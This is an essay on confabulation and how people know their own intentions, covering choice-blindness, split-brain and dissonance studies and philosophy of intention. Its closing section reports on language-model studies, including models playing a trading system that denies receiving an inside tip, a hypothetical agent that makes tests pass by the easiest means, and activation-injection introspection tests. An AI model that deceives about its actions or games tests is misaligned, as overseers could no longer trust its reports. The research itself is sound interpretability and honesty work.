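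Shoppers immediately noticed about 14 per cent of the swaps, for both jam and tea. They noticed about a third in total, including cases where they said only that the sample was somehow stronger or sweeter the second time. They noticed no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit. Those who missed a swap were as confident in their choice as those who had received their favourite. Hall and colleagues had promised half of the shoppers their chosen product to take home, expecting this to make them more careful. It made no difference for jam, and with tea these shoppers noticed fewer swaps (20 per cent against 46). Indifference therefore doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, although a free packet of tea is a small incentive.

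If people invent reasons after a swap but remember them after a real choice, the two sorts of answer might differ in ways that raters miss. In a 2006 follow-up, Johansson and colleagues looked for such differences in 391 spoken reasons from a new experiment with faces. Half of the participants answered briefly, averaging about 20 words, and the experimenter encouraged the other half to keep talking for up to a minute. They compared how often people hedged, paused, laughed, used rare words or talked about something other than the choice. Only two differences were statistically significant, both in the long answers. After real choices, people used slightly more nouns (8.9 per cent of words against 7.8) and more positive adjectives (4.7 per cent against 3.7). Neither difference appeared in the explanations from the 2005 experiment.

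The results are best read as showing no reliable difference, because the researchers made nearly fifty comparisons, and at the usual 5 per cent threshold about two would come out significant by chance. This applies even to the result for positive adjectives, which is plausible because people should be a little warmer about the face they really preferred.

The 2005 article raised the possibility that confabulation is the norm, in which case anyone who thinks a report is truthful has to argue for it. The word counts can't settle this, because there are only so many things to say about a face, and a true reason for liking one sounds much like an invented reason. The people who accurately reported how much they cared about a home's size or kitchen show that explanations of choices aren't always invented.

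### Did they really not notice?

People who explain a choice they did not make may have noticed the swap and said nothing. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) tested this with 41 people who chose between pairs of colour photographs on a computer. Eight times, the picture each person had chosen was replaced with the other one, which they looked at for five seconds before explaining the choice. They objected aloud to 56 per cent of the swaps. When the researchers later told them about the swaps and showed them all the pairs again, they correctly identified 84 per cent of the swaps. The ten people who had never objected identified nearly seven of their eight swaps on average. Nine of the ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight admitted that they had still given reasons for choosing them.

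Someone who identifies a swap afterwards may not have noticed it at the time. Anna might remember which photograph she had to explain, see that she prefers the other one, and conclude that they were swapped. But 30 of the 41 participants mentioned the wrong pictures before anyone had told them about the trick. Participants' pupils, which widen with surprise, also widened more after swaps than after real choices, even when they said nothing. Pupils could react to a mismatch that the person isn't aware of, though, so the interviews are better evidence that people noticed swaps without saying so.

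People in that experiment often knew about the swap and kept quiet. We can't assume the same of participants in the 2005 card experiment. Counting their answers to the first general question, about whether anything had seemed odd, would have added only one detected swap. They also saw three swaps instead of eight, and they held a physical card. It is easy to suspect that a computer has shown the wrong picture, but people have little reason to think that a card has changed while being passed across a table.

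Politeness also can't explain why people miss swaps they have been asked to find. *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection* (Vogel, 2024), a doctoral thesis from the Lund group, describes an online experiment in which 200 people chose between faces. Half of them were told that there would be swaps and asked to catch them. They still missed 24 per cent of the swaps, while the other half missed 58 per cent.

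Mouratidou, in *Choice awareness and manipulation blindness*, prefers the term "manipulation blindness", because people who miss the swap may still have been aware of their choice when they made it. Some evidence from financial choices supports this distinction, as it suggests that people can miss a swap and still talk about what they originally wanted. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* reports that 100 participants caught at most 37 per cent of swaps. Of the answers from people who had noticed nothing, 62 per cent kept to the original preference and 20 per cent implied a significant change.

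### Half an hour on one face

The main reply to the Lund experiments is that the researchers asked the wrong question. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) argue that "why did you choose her?" prompts people to justify a choice, though with help they could describe how they made it. They repeated the card trick with 30 students and let them take as long as they liked to choose. The experimenter swapped the pictures up to three times for each student. After two of these swaps, the experimenter handed over the swapped picture and asked for reasons in the usual way.

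On the remaining swap, the student got the card face down, and the interviewer spent 17 to 45 minutes helping her recall the moment of choice. The interviewer asked her to imagine hearing the original question again and seeing the two faces, then asked what she had looked at first, what happened next, and how she knew that she had decided. The interviewer never asked why, and tried not to suggest anything about the faces. If the student drifted into general remarks about her taste, the interviewer brought her back to this choice. She turned the card over only after the interview.

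Students detected 20 of 25 swaps (80 per cent) with the guided questions and 16 of 48 (33 per cent) without them. These totals include swaps that students recognised only later, some of them after hearing about the trick. When they saw the card, students noticed 32 per cent of swaps with the guided questions and 10 per cent without them. That is still a large difference, and it is more impressive because the students who answered the guided questions had last seen the face half an hour earlier.

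The result shows that people often retain information about a choice that a quick "why?" doesn't bring out. It doesn't show which part of the interview helped. Thinking about a face for half an hour might improve anyone's memory of it, even if the questions weren't about choosing. A comparison group that spent as long describing the pictures would have tested this. The interviewer also knew which cards were swapped. Petitmengin and colleagues argue that this couldn't matter as long as the interviewer revealed nothing about the faces, and they checked the recordings, but using a second interviewer who didn't know would have been safer.

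Catching the swap also does not mean that a student knew why she made her choice. The guided students gave detailed accounts of choosing, such as holding one face in mind and laying it over the other "like a tracing". If a student remembers that the woman she chose wore earrings, she will notice when the woman on the card has none. She may still be wrong about whether the earrings influenced her choice. To check that, the researchers would have had to compare her account with what drove her choices, as Morris and colleagues did with homes.

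### Learning to like the other face

An invented reason can affect what people want next. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013), 40 people chose between pairs of faces and were sometimes shown the face they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They then chose from the same pairs again, without any swaps. People repeated their original choice 93 per cent of the time if it had not been swapped, but only 57 per cent of the time if it had.

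The swaps also changed people's ratings. On a ten-point scale, people rated the face they had originally chosen 1.49 points above the other one when there was no swap, but 0.35 points below it after a swap. When they rated the faces one at a time at the end, their original choice was ahead by 1.2 points without a swap and 0.2 points after one, so the effect had faded but not disappeared.

These figures include the swaps people noticed. After unnoticed swaps, 44 per cent of people returned to their first choice, compared with 83 per cent after noticed ones. Being fooled may not explain the whole difference, because people with a strong preference may be more likely both to notice a swap and to choose the same face again. Comparing all the swapped choices with all the real ones avoids this problem.

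The experiment also avoids a flaw in older research on whether choosing something makes people like it more. In the usual design, people rate some paintings, choose between two with similar ratings, and rate them all again. The chosen painting's rating tends to rise and the rejected one's tends to fall. Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out in 2010 that this can happen even if choosing changes nothing. Suppose Anna gives two paintings a 6 but really likes the first slightly better. She will probably choose the first, and for the same reason she will probably rate it higher next time. Chen and Risen found the same pattern when people chose after both rounds of rating, too late for the choice to affect them. In the swapping experiment, the experimenter decides which face people believe they chose, so their hidden preferences can't produce the result.

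But believing they chose a face may not be enough to make people prefer it. Everyone in this experiment also had to explain the swapped choice aloud, and talking about the face's good points might have made them like it, much as writing down reasons made some of the women in Wilson's study choose a humorous poster. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of explaining the choice from the effect of believing they had made it.

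### The shovel and the chicken shed

Some of the most striking invented reasons come from people whose corpus callosum, the band of nerve fibres that joins the brain's two halves, has been cut to treat severe epilepsy. Speech depends mainly on the left half. Each half first receives whatever appears on the opposite side of the point where the person is looking, and mainly controls the opposite hand. An experimenter can therefore flash a picture on one side and get one half of the brain to guide an action without the other half receiving the picture that prompted it.

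In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested a patient known as P.S. They flashed a picture of a chicken's claw on his right and a snowy scene on his left, then asked him to point to matching pictures. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left to a shovel, which matched the snow. When they asked why, P.S. said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The part of his brain that produced this answer had received the image of the claw but not the snowy scene.

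In a similar test, the instruction to walk appeared on a patient's left. He got up and, when the experimenter asked where he was going, said he was going to get a Coke. He was reporting an intention while he acted, but his answer was false about why he stood up. He may well have formed that intention as he answered, though, and he might have come back with a Coke if nobody had stopped him.

Gazzaniga attributed such answers to an "interpreter" in the left half of the brain, a process that fits an explanation to whatever the person finds himself doing. The chicken-shed answer is unusually good evidence of confabulation because the experimenters knew exactly what had prompted the left hand. It is weaker evidence about everyone else, because surgery had cut P.S. off from the information he needed. He would probably have mentioned the snow if he had known about it.

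Later work also shows that one can't assume a split-brain patient's speech is always cut off from what appears on his left, though this doesn't make P.S.'s answer correct. In 2017, Yair Pinto and others tested two split-brain patients who could say what had appeared on either side of their vision, and where, and could respond with either hand. The patients still couldn't compare a picture on one side with a picture on the other. Gazzaniga and Lukas Volz replied that one half of the brain can pass hints to the other through the patient's own movements, and that other nerve pathways survive the operation. Patients have often had years to learn such workarounds, and their brains may have developed unusually because of the epilepsy.

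The left-sided location is in doubt too. Vogel scanned 57 people while they silently explained their choices of faces, and compared their brain activity when they had missed a swap with their activity when they explained a real choice. The extra activity after a missed swap was all on the right. It included areas involved in working out what others are thinking, checking memories and controlling thought. Vogel concludes that people explain themselves with the same processes they use to explain others, and work harder at it when a true memory conflicts with a false belief about what they chose.

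The scans don't establish that interpretation, though it is reasonable. These areas are active in many tasks, so researchers can't tell from their activity exactly what someone was doing. The comparison shows only where activity increased after a swap, so it can't show that ordinary explanations are interpretations too. People explained their choices silently, so nobody could check whether their explanations were false. When the thesis appeared, the scanning study was still an unpublished manuscript.

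### Inference or discomfort?

The interpreter is mainly a proposal about how the brain produces an explanation. It doesn't explain why people then believe the explanation, or change what they want to fit it. In the late 1960s, Daryl Bem proposed self-perception theory, which holds that when people's feelings are weak or unclear, they learn their own attitudes by watching what they do. If Anna finds that she has eaten three slices of a cake, she concludes that she likes it, as a colleague watching her would. On this view, someone holding a swapped face believes she picked it, so she infers that she must have found it attractive.

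Leon Festinger's older theory of cognitive dissonance is that people feel uncomfortable when their actions and beliefs conflict, and change their beliefs to relieve the discomfort. In his 1959 experiment with James Carlsmith, students did an hour of tedious tasks and then told another student that the tasks were enjoyable. Those paid a dollar to say so later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than those paid 20 dollars did. Festinger argued that 20 dollars was enough to justify the lie but a dollar wasn't, so the students paid a dollar felt uncomfortable until they persuaded themselves that what they had said was true. Bem thought discomfort wasn't needed to explain the result. Anyone who hears a man praise a task for a dollar will suspect that he means it, and the man may draw the same conclusion about himself.

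Both theories predict that result, but in 1974 Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper tested a case where they differ. They gave people a harmless pill before asking them to write an essay against their own opinion, and told some that the pill would make them tense. People who could blame the pill for their tension didn't move towards the opinion in the essay, but those who expected no side effects did. This is hard to explain if people calmly infer their opinions from their essays, because the pill doesn't change what the essay says. Three years later, Zanna, Cooper and Russell Fazio proposed that each theory is right in some cases, with people inferring an attitude from an action when it is close to what they already thought, and feeling discomfort when it goes well against it.

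Choice blindness with faces seems mostly to fit Bem's account. The two faces are often about equally attractive, and someone who hasn't noticed a swap has no obvious conflict to feel uncomfortable about. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) adds some evidence that people infer their choices from their actions. Participants dragged a cursor to the face they preferred. On some trials the software pushed the cursor towards the wrong face but also swapped the faces, so participants still got the one they wanted. According to Vogel's thesis, they rejected it 59 per cent of the time, very confidently, and were then much less likely to choose that face again. They had seen the cursor go the wrong way and sensibly concluded that they must have got the wrong face.

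Discomfort may still play a part. People's pupils widened after swaps they didn't report, which suggests surprise, and surprise might be unpleasant. Repeating the card trick with Zanna and Cooper's pill would help test this. If people who expected the pill to make them tense still came to prefer the swapped face, discomfort probably isn't what changes the preference.

### Is rationalising useful?

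These theories describe how people rationalise but don't explain what they gain by it. Cushman (2020) starts from the fact that much of what people do comes from habit, instinct or social custom, without any weighing of beliefs and desires. These sources can still contain useful information. Suppose Anna always opens the kitchen window before frying onions because her mother did. When someone asks why, she says that the smoke would set off the alarm. She had never thought about the alarm before, so it wasn't her motive. But the smoke probably would set off the alarm, and that may be why her mother began opening the window.

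Once Anna has the belief, she can use it in ways that the habit doesn't allow. In a friend's kitchen with no window, she can turn on the extractor fan. Cushman calls it representational exchange when information moves from one form to another, here from a habit to a belief she can reason with. He thinks the same can happen with desires. A child whose instinct keeps her away from a cliff edge may conclude that she wants to avoid falling, and then plan accordingly.

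The argument depends on the action having come from a source that contained useful information. When an experimenter secretly swaps the face a participant chose, a preference based on the new face contains no information about the participant. Cushman can reply that such swaps are rare outside the laboratory, and that a practice can be useful overall even if it fails there. P.S.'s explanation about the chicken shed is harder for him to answer. P.S.'s left hand pointed to the shovel because of the snow, so the action did contain good information about what was on the screen, but the explanation lost it. A rationalisation is useful only if it recovers what the action was responding to, and a plausible one may not.

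Several commentaries published with Cushman's article dispute the claim on other grounds. Jonathan Ellis and Eric Schwitzgebel say he does not describe the typical case. Rationalising usually means looking for arguments that favour a conclusion one wants to reach, which need not follow an action. For example, a man who wants to keep the extra change from a shop can find reasons why the shop deserves to lose it. Explaining how people might learn from their habits doesn't make this sort of reasoning more respectable, and the explanation can hide the harm such reasoning does.

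Jake Quilty-Dunn argues that people who change their attitudes to reduce dissonance are protecting their view of themselves as competent, moral and consistent. This may keep them motivated, but it doesn't extract true beliefs. Kyle Stanford, Ashley Thomas and Barbara Sarnecka similarly object that rationalising can help people act well by making their beliefs less accurate. They think its main benefit is social, because someone who sticks to the reasons she has given is easier to predict and therefore a more attractive partner.

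The objection from self-image seems to me the hardest to answer, because the dissonance experiments are among Cushman's own examples of rationalisation.

People should change their attitudes most when an action makes them look foolish or dishonest, if Quilty-Dunn is right. Cushman's account implies that it should matter more whether the action came from a source worth learning from. People should then adopt reasons more readily for a habit that has worked well for them than for an action they chose by tossing a coin.

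One way to test the social explanation is to vary the audience. In the card trick, an experimenter sits across the table waiting for an answer, and having none would be awkward. But Vogel's online participants only had to report which facial feature had mattered most, and after failing to notice a swap, they too became more likely to choose the face they had first rejected. People may have learned to explain themselves for the sake of others, but their explanations seem to influence them even when nobody else is in the room.

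## Is a statement of intention a report at all?

Psychologists who swap photographs or hide a cause treat what people say about themselves as an accurate or inaccurate claim about something already there. It is natural to treat Anna's "I opened it for some fresh air" this way. But if she says "I'm going to open the window" and then stays in her chair, her colleague may think she should get up, not that she should correct what she said. Several philosophers think people know their intentions mainly because they form them, not because they are good at detecting them. If so, the experiments on confabulation matter much more for some statements of intention than for others.

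### The shopper and the detective

"I'm going to be sick" and "I'm going for a walk" have the same grammar. A speaker can defend the first with evidence, such as the oysters she ate, but she will defend the second by saying what is good about a walk, perhaps that it is a fine evening. In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe used this difference to separate expressions of intention from predictions. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a statement about one's own future action expresses an intention if someone can ask "Why?" and expect a reason for acting.

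Anscombe applied the same question to what people are doing now. An action is intentional if "Why are you doing that?" applies to it in this sense, and the agent can reject the question by saying that she didn't know she was doing it. Anna knows that she is opening the window but not that her chair has scratched the floor, so she can give a reason only for opening the window. She also doesn't have to observe her hand on the latch, or infer anything from where she is standing, to know what she is doing.

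In Anscombe's best-known example, a man goes round the shops with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's list says butter and he comes home with margarine, he has made a mistake in his shopping, and crossing out "butter" won't fix it. If the detective has written "butter", the detective's list is wrong and he should correct it. A statement of intention is like the shopper's list. When someone fails to do what she says she is doing, and has no false belief about how to do it or whether it is possible, "the mistake is not one of judgment but of performance" (Anscombe, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

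This explains why Anna's colleague would want her to get up. His doubt about the fresh air is different, because he can see that she is opening the window and wonders what she is opening it for. Suppose the shopper has two lists in his pocket, one from his wife and one of his own, and both begin with butter. If he says he is following his wife's list when he is following his own, his statement is false, and he can't correct the mistake by buying something else. Anscombe's example shows that failing to carry out an intention need not make a statement of it false, but people can still be wrong about which intention they have.

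Anscombe didn't think that a person could settle what he intends just by saying it. In another of her examples, a man pumps water into a house, knowing that someone has poisoned it. If someone asks why he is poisoning the people inside, he replies that he doesn't care about that and is only doing his job. He might even have told himself so while he pumped. Anscombe points out that we can then ask why he told himself this, and the answer may be that he didn't want to think about whose side he was on. Telling oneself a purpose is itself an action, and a person may do it for a purpose he doesn't mention.

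She also suggests a way for others to check a stated purpose. Suppose the colleague tells Anna that the neighbours are burning rubbish. If Anna agrees that the air outside is foul and opens the window anyway, she can't be doing it for fresh air.

Confabulation experiments are only weak evidence against Anscombe's view. The passers-by who praised their stockings didn't know that position had influenced their choice, but she distinguished a person's reasons from the mental causes of an action, and people can know their reasons without knowing all the causes. When P.S. explained the shovel by the chicken shed, the side of his brain that produced speech had no access to what had guided his left hand. He probably found out what the hand was doing by looking, so he lacked the kind of knowledge she had in mind. The timing experiments matter even less to her account, because she denied that an intention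 is an event that sets off the movement. Her view would face a stronger objection if people were often wrong about their purpose while they were still acting, but few experiments have tested this.

### Ten carbon copies

Donald Davidson thought that people can do something intentionally without knowing they are doing it. In his example, a man presses hard as he writes, trying to make ten legible carbon copies. He isn't at all sure the pressure will reach the bottom sheet. If it does, he makes ten copies intentionally, but while he is writing he knows only that he is trying to.

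Some philosophers reply that he intended only to try, but this seems wrong, because he would then have done everything he intended even if the bottom sheet had stayed blank. Others, including Michael Thompson, say that "making ten copies" describes something under way, as "crossing the road" does. A woman can be crossing a road even if a car hits her before she reaches the other side. So the man may know that he is making ten copies without knowing that he will end up with ten.

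This reply works less well for intentions about the future. Someone may intend to post her bills on the way to work but, knowing how forgetful she is, not believe that she will. Kieran Setiya suggests a looser connection, in which forming an intention makes a person more confident that she will act than she would otherwise be. Davidson's position may also be more complex than the example suggests. In *Davidson on Practical Knowledge*, Hunter (2015) finds that Davidson's early writings give agents' beliefs about their actions a subtler role than the standard interpretation allows.

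Anscombe compared people's knowledge of their own actions to the knowledge of a man who directs a building project without seeing it. But what does he know if the workers ignore his orders? John McDowell, in a passage that Ozaltun quotes, answers that a statement of what one is doing must be "true in the ordinary way" to express knowledge. The director would then know what he had ordered, but not what the workers were building.

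The copier example is reassuring if we only want to know his goal, because he has no doubt that he wants ten copies even though he is unsure whether the tenth is coming out. The people who chose stockings, by contrast, could see which pair they had picked but didn't know what had made them pick it. Someone can therefore be right about their goal, their success or their reasons without being right about the other two.

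### Plans and expectations

Michael Bratman's account focuses on what happens after a person forms an intention. Suppose Anna decides to see the dentist at three on Thursday. She then treats the question of whether to go as settled unless something changes, and she turns down a meeting at that time. Her plan is partial at first, and she fills in details, such as which bus to take, as Thursday approaches. Her intention is the state that plays this part in her planning, whether or not she puts it into words.

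On Bratman's account, "I'm going to the dentist on Thursday" reports a state that Anna is already in, and others can check the report against how she plans. If she accepts a meeting at the same time without hesitating, she has either forgotten the plan or never had it. The account does not guarantee that people are right about their own plans.

Bratman's view is also compatible with confabulation. The split-brain patient who said he was going to get a Coke was wrong about why he had stood up. But if he went on to feel in his pocket for change and walk to the machine, by then he had a plan to get one.

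People can also aim at something without planning on it. Suppose someone enters two competitions, knowing that the rules forbid anyone to win both. She can sensibly try to win each. Bratman holds that rational intentions must be consistent with one another and with a person's beliefs, so he concludes that she intends to try for each prize but doesn't intend to win both. If asked what she is aiming at, she can truthfully name either prize, though she isn't counting on winning either.

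David Velleman went further than Bratman and treated an intention as a kind of belief about what one will do. In his 1989 book, intentions are "self-fulfilling expectations" that a person forms because she wants them to come true. People want to know what they are doing. If Anna expects to open the window, opening it will make her right. Her wish to understand herself adds to any reasons she already had for wanting fresh air, so the expectation helps bring about the action.

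Ordinary speech fits quite well with the idea that intending to do something involves believing you will do it. People express intentions by saying "I'm going to", and it sounds odd to say "I intend to come, but I might not." However, Levy (2018), in *Why Cognitivism?*, finds none of the standard arguments for building belief into intention compelling. Anscombe's book closes with cases in which people intend something but don't believe they will do it, such as a man who is determined not to talk under torture but is sure that he will.

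Paul Grice complained that if deciding means forming a belief without evidence, it is "a case of licensed wishful thinking". He thought that people work out what they will do from what they have decided and what they know about their abilities. Velleman replies that someone who decides has enough evidence as soon as she forms the belief, because she knows that such beliefs tend to make themselves true. Critics answer that a man at the edge of a chasm could then believe he will clear it with no evidence that he can jump that far, if believing it would get him across.

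Bratman objected that people who expect to trip on a step or mispronounce a name don't usually feel any pull towards doing so, even though it would prove them right. The small size of the question-behaviour effect may also count against Velleman. If people strongly tended to fulfil their expectations, asking them about a future action should affect what they do more than it does. Velleman could reply that most people already expected to do one thing or the other before anyone asked.

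If Velleman is right, a confabulated reason could also influence what people do next. Someone who now believes she likes the face on a swapped card has a motive to choose it next time. But that belief can't have caused her original choice, because she formed it afterwards.

### Deciding instead of looking

If someone asks Anna whether she believes it will rain, she looks at the sky. She answers a question about her belief by answering one about the weather, and the philosopher Richard Moran calls this transparency. Similarly, if a friend asks what she intends to do on Thursday, she can answer by thinking about what would be worth doing and then deciding.

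Moran thinks that people speak with authority about their attitudes because it is up to them what those attitudes are. He imagines someone who perceives all her own mental states without error but has no power to affect them. McGeer, in *The Moral Development of First-Person Authority*, uses the case to show that someone with perfect inner observation could still be only a spectator of her own mind, knowing no more about it than a telepath could.

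Moran's method is less useful to someone who wants to know what an agent intended before being asked. If Anna had no plans for Thursday and decides to run, "I'm going to run" is true from that moment, but it doesn't reveal what she intended a minute earlier. She also can't use the method to find out why she opened the window. If she considered the reasons in favour of opening it, she would learn what justified her action, which may not be what motivated it.

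Moran doesn't think first-person authority requires people always to know best what is in their minds, so inaccurate self-reports don't refute him. But Strijbos and de Bruin (2015), in *Self-Interpretation as First-Person Mindshaping*, point out that unnoticed influences can also affect people's deliberation. Even sound deliberation may not change what someone does. They describe a parent who keeps working late, although he concludes every time he thinks it over that time with his children matters more than a promotion. His partner eventually stops listening to his conclusions and wants him to change his habits.

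A related problem is that a person can settle what she wants by deliberating and find that the answer doesn't last. The women who wrote down their reasons before choosing a poster may have reached sincere verdicts in the way Moran recommends, yet they were less satisfied with their posters a few weeks later.

### Interpreting oneself

Peter Carruthers thinks that people learn their own intentions much as they learn other people's, by "turning our mindreading capacities upon ourselves". On his view, Anna has more to go on than her colleague, since she can hear herself think that it's stuffy and feel herself getting bored. But she still has to work out from these clues what she is trying to do, which she does too quickly to notice. Carruthers therefore disagrees with Anscombe, who denied that people know what they are doing by observation or inference.

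He also goes further than Nisbett and Wilson, who allowed that people may know privately whether they are pursuing a particular intention. Confabulation is a large part of the case for his view. If people always interpret themselves, we should expect them to give false answers as readily and confidently as true ones, because they arrive at both in the same way. Philosophers who believe people have more direct access to their own minds have to explain why people can't tell when they are interpreting themselves instead.

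They can reply that people might interpret themselves only when they lack better information, as P.S. did. The participants who chose between homes reported their own weights more accurately than observers who had seen all hundred of their choices. Carruthers can say that the participants had more clues, so his view is hard to test by measuring accuracy alone.

An intention that has left few clues would be a better test. Suppose Anna decided last week to visit the zoo next Thursday and has done nothing about it since. She can tell a friend about her plan at once, though there is no behaviour to interpret. Carruthers can reply that she remembers telling herself she would go. But she would then have to recognise those words as a decision rather than an idle thought, and it is not obvious that she does this in the way she would interpret a stranger's words.

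### Living up to what one said

Victoria McGeer agrees with Moran that people have authority over their minds as authors, but she thinks that making a decision is often only the beginning. Someone who says what she intends leads others to expect it of her, and as she grows up she learns to make her words and actions match. If they don't, she can change what she does, explain, apologise or take back what she said. McGeer calls the knowledge people gain in this way "maker's knowledge".

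One of McGeer's examples is Farebrother, the clergyman in George Eliot's novel *Middlemarch*. He loves Mary Garth, but has resolved to support his young friend Fred Vincy, who loves her too. When Fred starts gambling again, Farebrother is tempted to let him ruin his chances. Instead he warns Fred and tells him about the temptation, because this is the best way to hold himself to his better intention. Moran puts enlisting friends in the same category as taking drugs, because both are ways of producing an attitude in oneself from outside. McGeer seems right that Farebrother is behaving admirably.

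Farebrother could do this only because he saw his own temptation clearly. On McGeer's account, shaping oneself still requires accurate self-observation, but for a different purpose. Someone who wants to live up to what she has said needs to notice when she is slipping. De Bruin, Jongepier and Strijbos argue in *Mental Agency as Self-Regulation* that people's declarations about their own minds are authoritative only to the extent that people take steps to live up to them.

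Strijbos and de Bruin apply this idea to an imagined variation on the stocking study in which the pairs really differ. A woman chooses one pair because of its position but believes she chose it for its knit. From then on she buys only stockings with that knit and recommends them to friends. Strijbos and de Bruin suggest that she earns the right to say she prefers that knit, although she was wrong about what led to her original choice.

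Years of buying the same knit would be good evidence that she came to prefer it. But concluding that she already preferred it when she reached for the stockings would be the error of deferred commitment. In a footnote, Strijbos and de Bruin raise the possibility that she had formed the preference at some point without noticing, and chose the pair for its knit after all. That contradicts their own example, in which position determined her choice. *Does Confabulation Pose a Threat to First-Person Authority?*, a later article by de Bruin and Strijbos, distinguishes self-knowledge from the special standing people give to what others say about themselves. Her friends can reasonably take her word for what she likes now without believing her account of why she chose that pair.

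Strijbos and de Bruin also suggest that a person confabulates when she claims an attitude but can't regulate herself well enough to live up to it. This is most persuasive for patients with severe amnesia who don't realise how much they forget, and so don't keep a diary or ask for help. Applying the word "confabulation" to ordinary broken resolutions stretches it too far. Someone can sincerely resolve to give up smoking and then fail, without having said anything false about her resolution.

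The swapped photographs raise a similar question over a few seconds. Someone who praises the face she rejected may be wrong about which one she prefers. Or she may now prefer it because she believes she chose it, in which case she is right about her present preference and wrong only in thinking she had it all along. When asked to choose again, people often pick the face they first rejected, which gives some support to the idea that their preference changed.

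In a 2018 study of political opinions, Thomas Strandberg and others could still detect the effect of such a swap a week later, and it was stronger when people had given reasons for the swapped answer. But even if people's preferences had changed lastingly, those reasons would not explain their original choice.

### Describing and committing

When Anna says "I'm going to run on Thursday," she describes her present state of mind and also commits herself to running. Anscombe noted that such a statement can turn out false because the speaker was lying or because she doesn't do what she said. People correct these two failures in different ways.

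If Anna hasn't decided to run when she says this, her description is false and she should correct the statement, even if a friend gets her to run on Thursday.

If she has decided to run and then stays at home out of laziness, her description was accurate, but she has failed to keep her commitment. She can run on Friday instead, or tell anyone who was waiting for her that she has changed her mind.

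A statement of intention made during an action can fail because the action fails or because the speaker gives the wrong purpose. Suppose Anna says that she is opening a window to let some air in. If the window jams, she should push harder. If she is opening it only to end the conversation, pushing harder won't make her statement true.

Once the action is over, Anna can no longer change it to fit what she says about it. Saying "I did it for some fresh air" may commit her to defending that reason, and perhaps to opening the window the next time the room is stuffy. But if she got up only to escape the conversation, the statement is false, however often she opens windows for fresh air later.

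## Does a language model have a goal before it states one?

When Anna says in the evening that, before she stood up, she had decided to get away from her colleague, nobody can check. Researchers can sometimes check a language model's claim about an earlier choice, because they know exactly what text the model had at every point. In some cases, they can show that the model had not made the choice it later reported. In others, the model seems to have something like a preference before it writes a word, and researchers can test how well it describes that preference.

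### A secret number

Suppose a user shows a model ten numbered options, tells it to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE", and later asks which one it chose. If the model says 7, that doesn't show that it picked 7 at the start and kept it to itself. The preprint *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) explains why, and names this mistake the error of deferred commitment.

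A model's activations depend only on the text so far and on its parameters, the numbers fixed in training. The text up to "DONE" is the same in every game, so the activations are the same too. If the model later answers 7 in one game and 3 in another, the difference first arose when the software drew the answer at random, so the model can't have been holding a different number in each game before the draw.

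Shkolnikov played this game with Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, two models whose parameters are public. Their answers spread across the ten options. In a comparison condition, the instructions also stated that the secret choice was option 8, and the models gave option 8 a probability of about 99.9 per cent. Each option had a two-digit value, and when Shkolnikov asked for the value instead of the option's number, the models got it right in all 160 cases.

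The same error can make a model seem to change its mind. Earlier in 2026, Yifan Luo and others asked a model what its secret was at several points in a guessing game, and interpreted its changing answers as a drifting belief. Shkolnikov found similar drift when nothing in the context determined the model's choice, and almost none when something did.

In another version, the software drew an answer at random and left it in the context. The models then favoured that answer in about 99 per cent of cases. When Shkolnikov asked why they had chosen it, they gave reasons for whichever option the draw had produced. If the instructions supplied both a choice and a reason, such as option 8 being even-numbered, the models gave that reason. An explanation made up after a draw might be right about why the model gave 7 a higher probability than 2, but it can't explain why one game produced a 7 and the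 next a 2, because chance decided that.

People in the card trick also defended whichever face they were handed, but they had made a real choice a few seconds earlier, whereas the models in the number game had not.

### What the game leaves open

The models reliably kept a secret choice once it was in the context, so Shkolnikov doesn't conclude that they are unable to keep one. A model that reasons in writing before it replies could also write a number in its reasoning and refer back to it later.

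The argument from identical activations rules out differences between runs, but not a goal that is the same in every run. Suppose training has given a software agent a strong tendency to get tests to pass by whatever means are easiest. The agent would have this tendency before it wrote anything. Its activations would be the same each time it started from the same prompt, but that would also be true of an agent without the tendency, so comparing runs wouldn't reveal it. Finding such a goal requires reading the activations or changing the situation, for example by unlocking the test file.

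The argument also applies less well once an agent has begun to work. Two runs of the same agent soon contain different text, so their activations differ too, and in one run the agent might lean towards a goal that appears in neither run's text.

Random draws also affect stated plans. In another experiment, Shkolnikov showed the models an equipment log and asked yes-or-no questions about it. Where the software's sampling rules left a false answer possible, about one sampled answer in five was false, even when the model had given the true answer a higher probability. If an agent's opening sentence has a 70 per cent chance of naming a date fault as its target and a 30 per cent chance of naming the failing test, then in about three runs out of ten it will announce that it is going to get the test to pass. The difference comes from the random draw, not from a decision the agent made only in those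 three runs. But once the announcement is in the context, it may steer the later steps, much as Anna can settle what she will do on Thursday by answering a question about it.

Putting a goal in the context doesn't guarantee that the model pursues it, either. Shkolnikov had the models play Alpha, a trading system that had bought shares on an inside tip, and asked whether Alpha had received the information before it was public. When denial protected the gains from the trade, telling Alpha that its objective was to maximise returns raised Gemma's preference for denial by 12 percentage points. When denial forfeited the gains, the objective should have pushed Gemma towards admitting the tip, but it still raised the preference for denial by 3 points. The increases for Qwen were 9 and 4 points.

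These figures come from positively worded questions in an exploratory analysis. The models may have been imitating a character who wants high returns, without working out how to get them. But they did poorly on questions testing whether they knew which answer cost money, so they may instead have been pursuing returns and misunderstanding the rules.

### Detecting an injected concept

If a model's activations do carry a goal, a user can learn it from the model only if the model can put it into words. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether versions of Claude can report something that a researcher has placed in their activations. Lindsey works for Anthropic, which makes Claude.

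Lindsey recorded a model's activations just after it had read a request to talk about bread, then subtracted its average activations for other words. The result was a list of numbers that roughly represents "bread". Lindsey then added these numbers to the activations at one layer while the model processed a different prompt. In that prompt, Lindsey explained that researchers could inject "thoughts" this way, and asked the model whether it detected one and what it was about.

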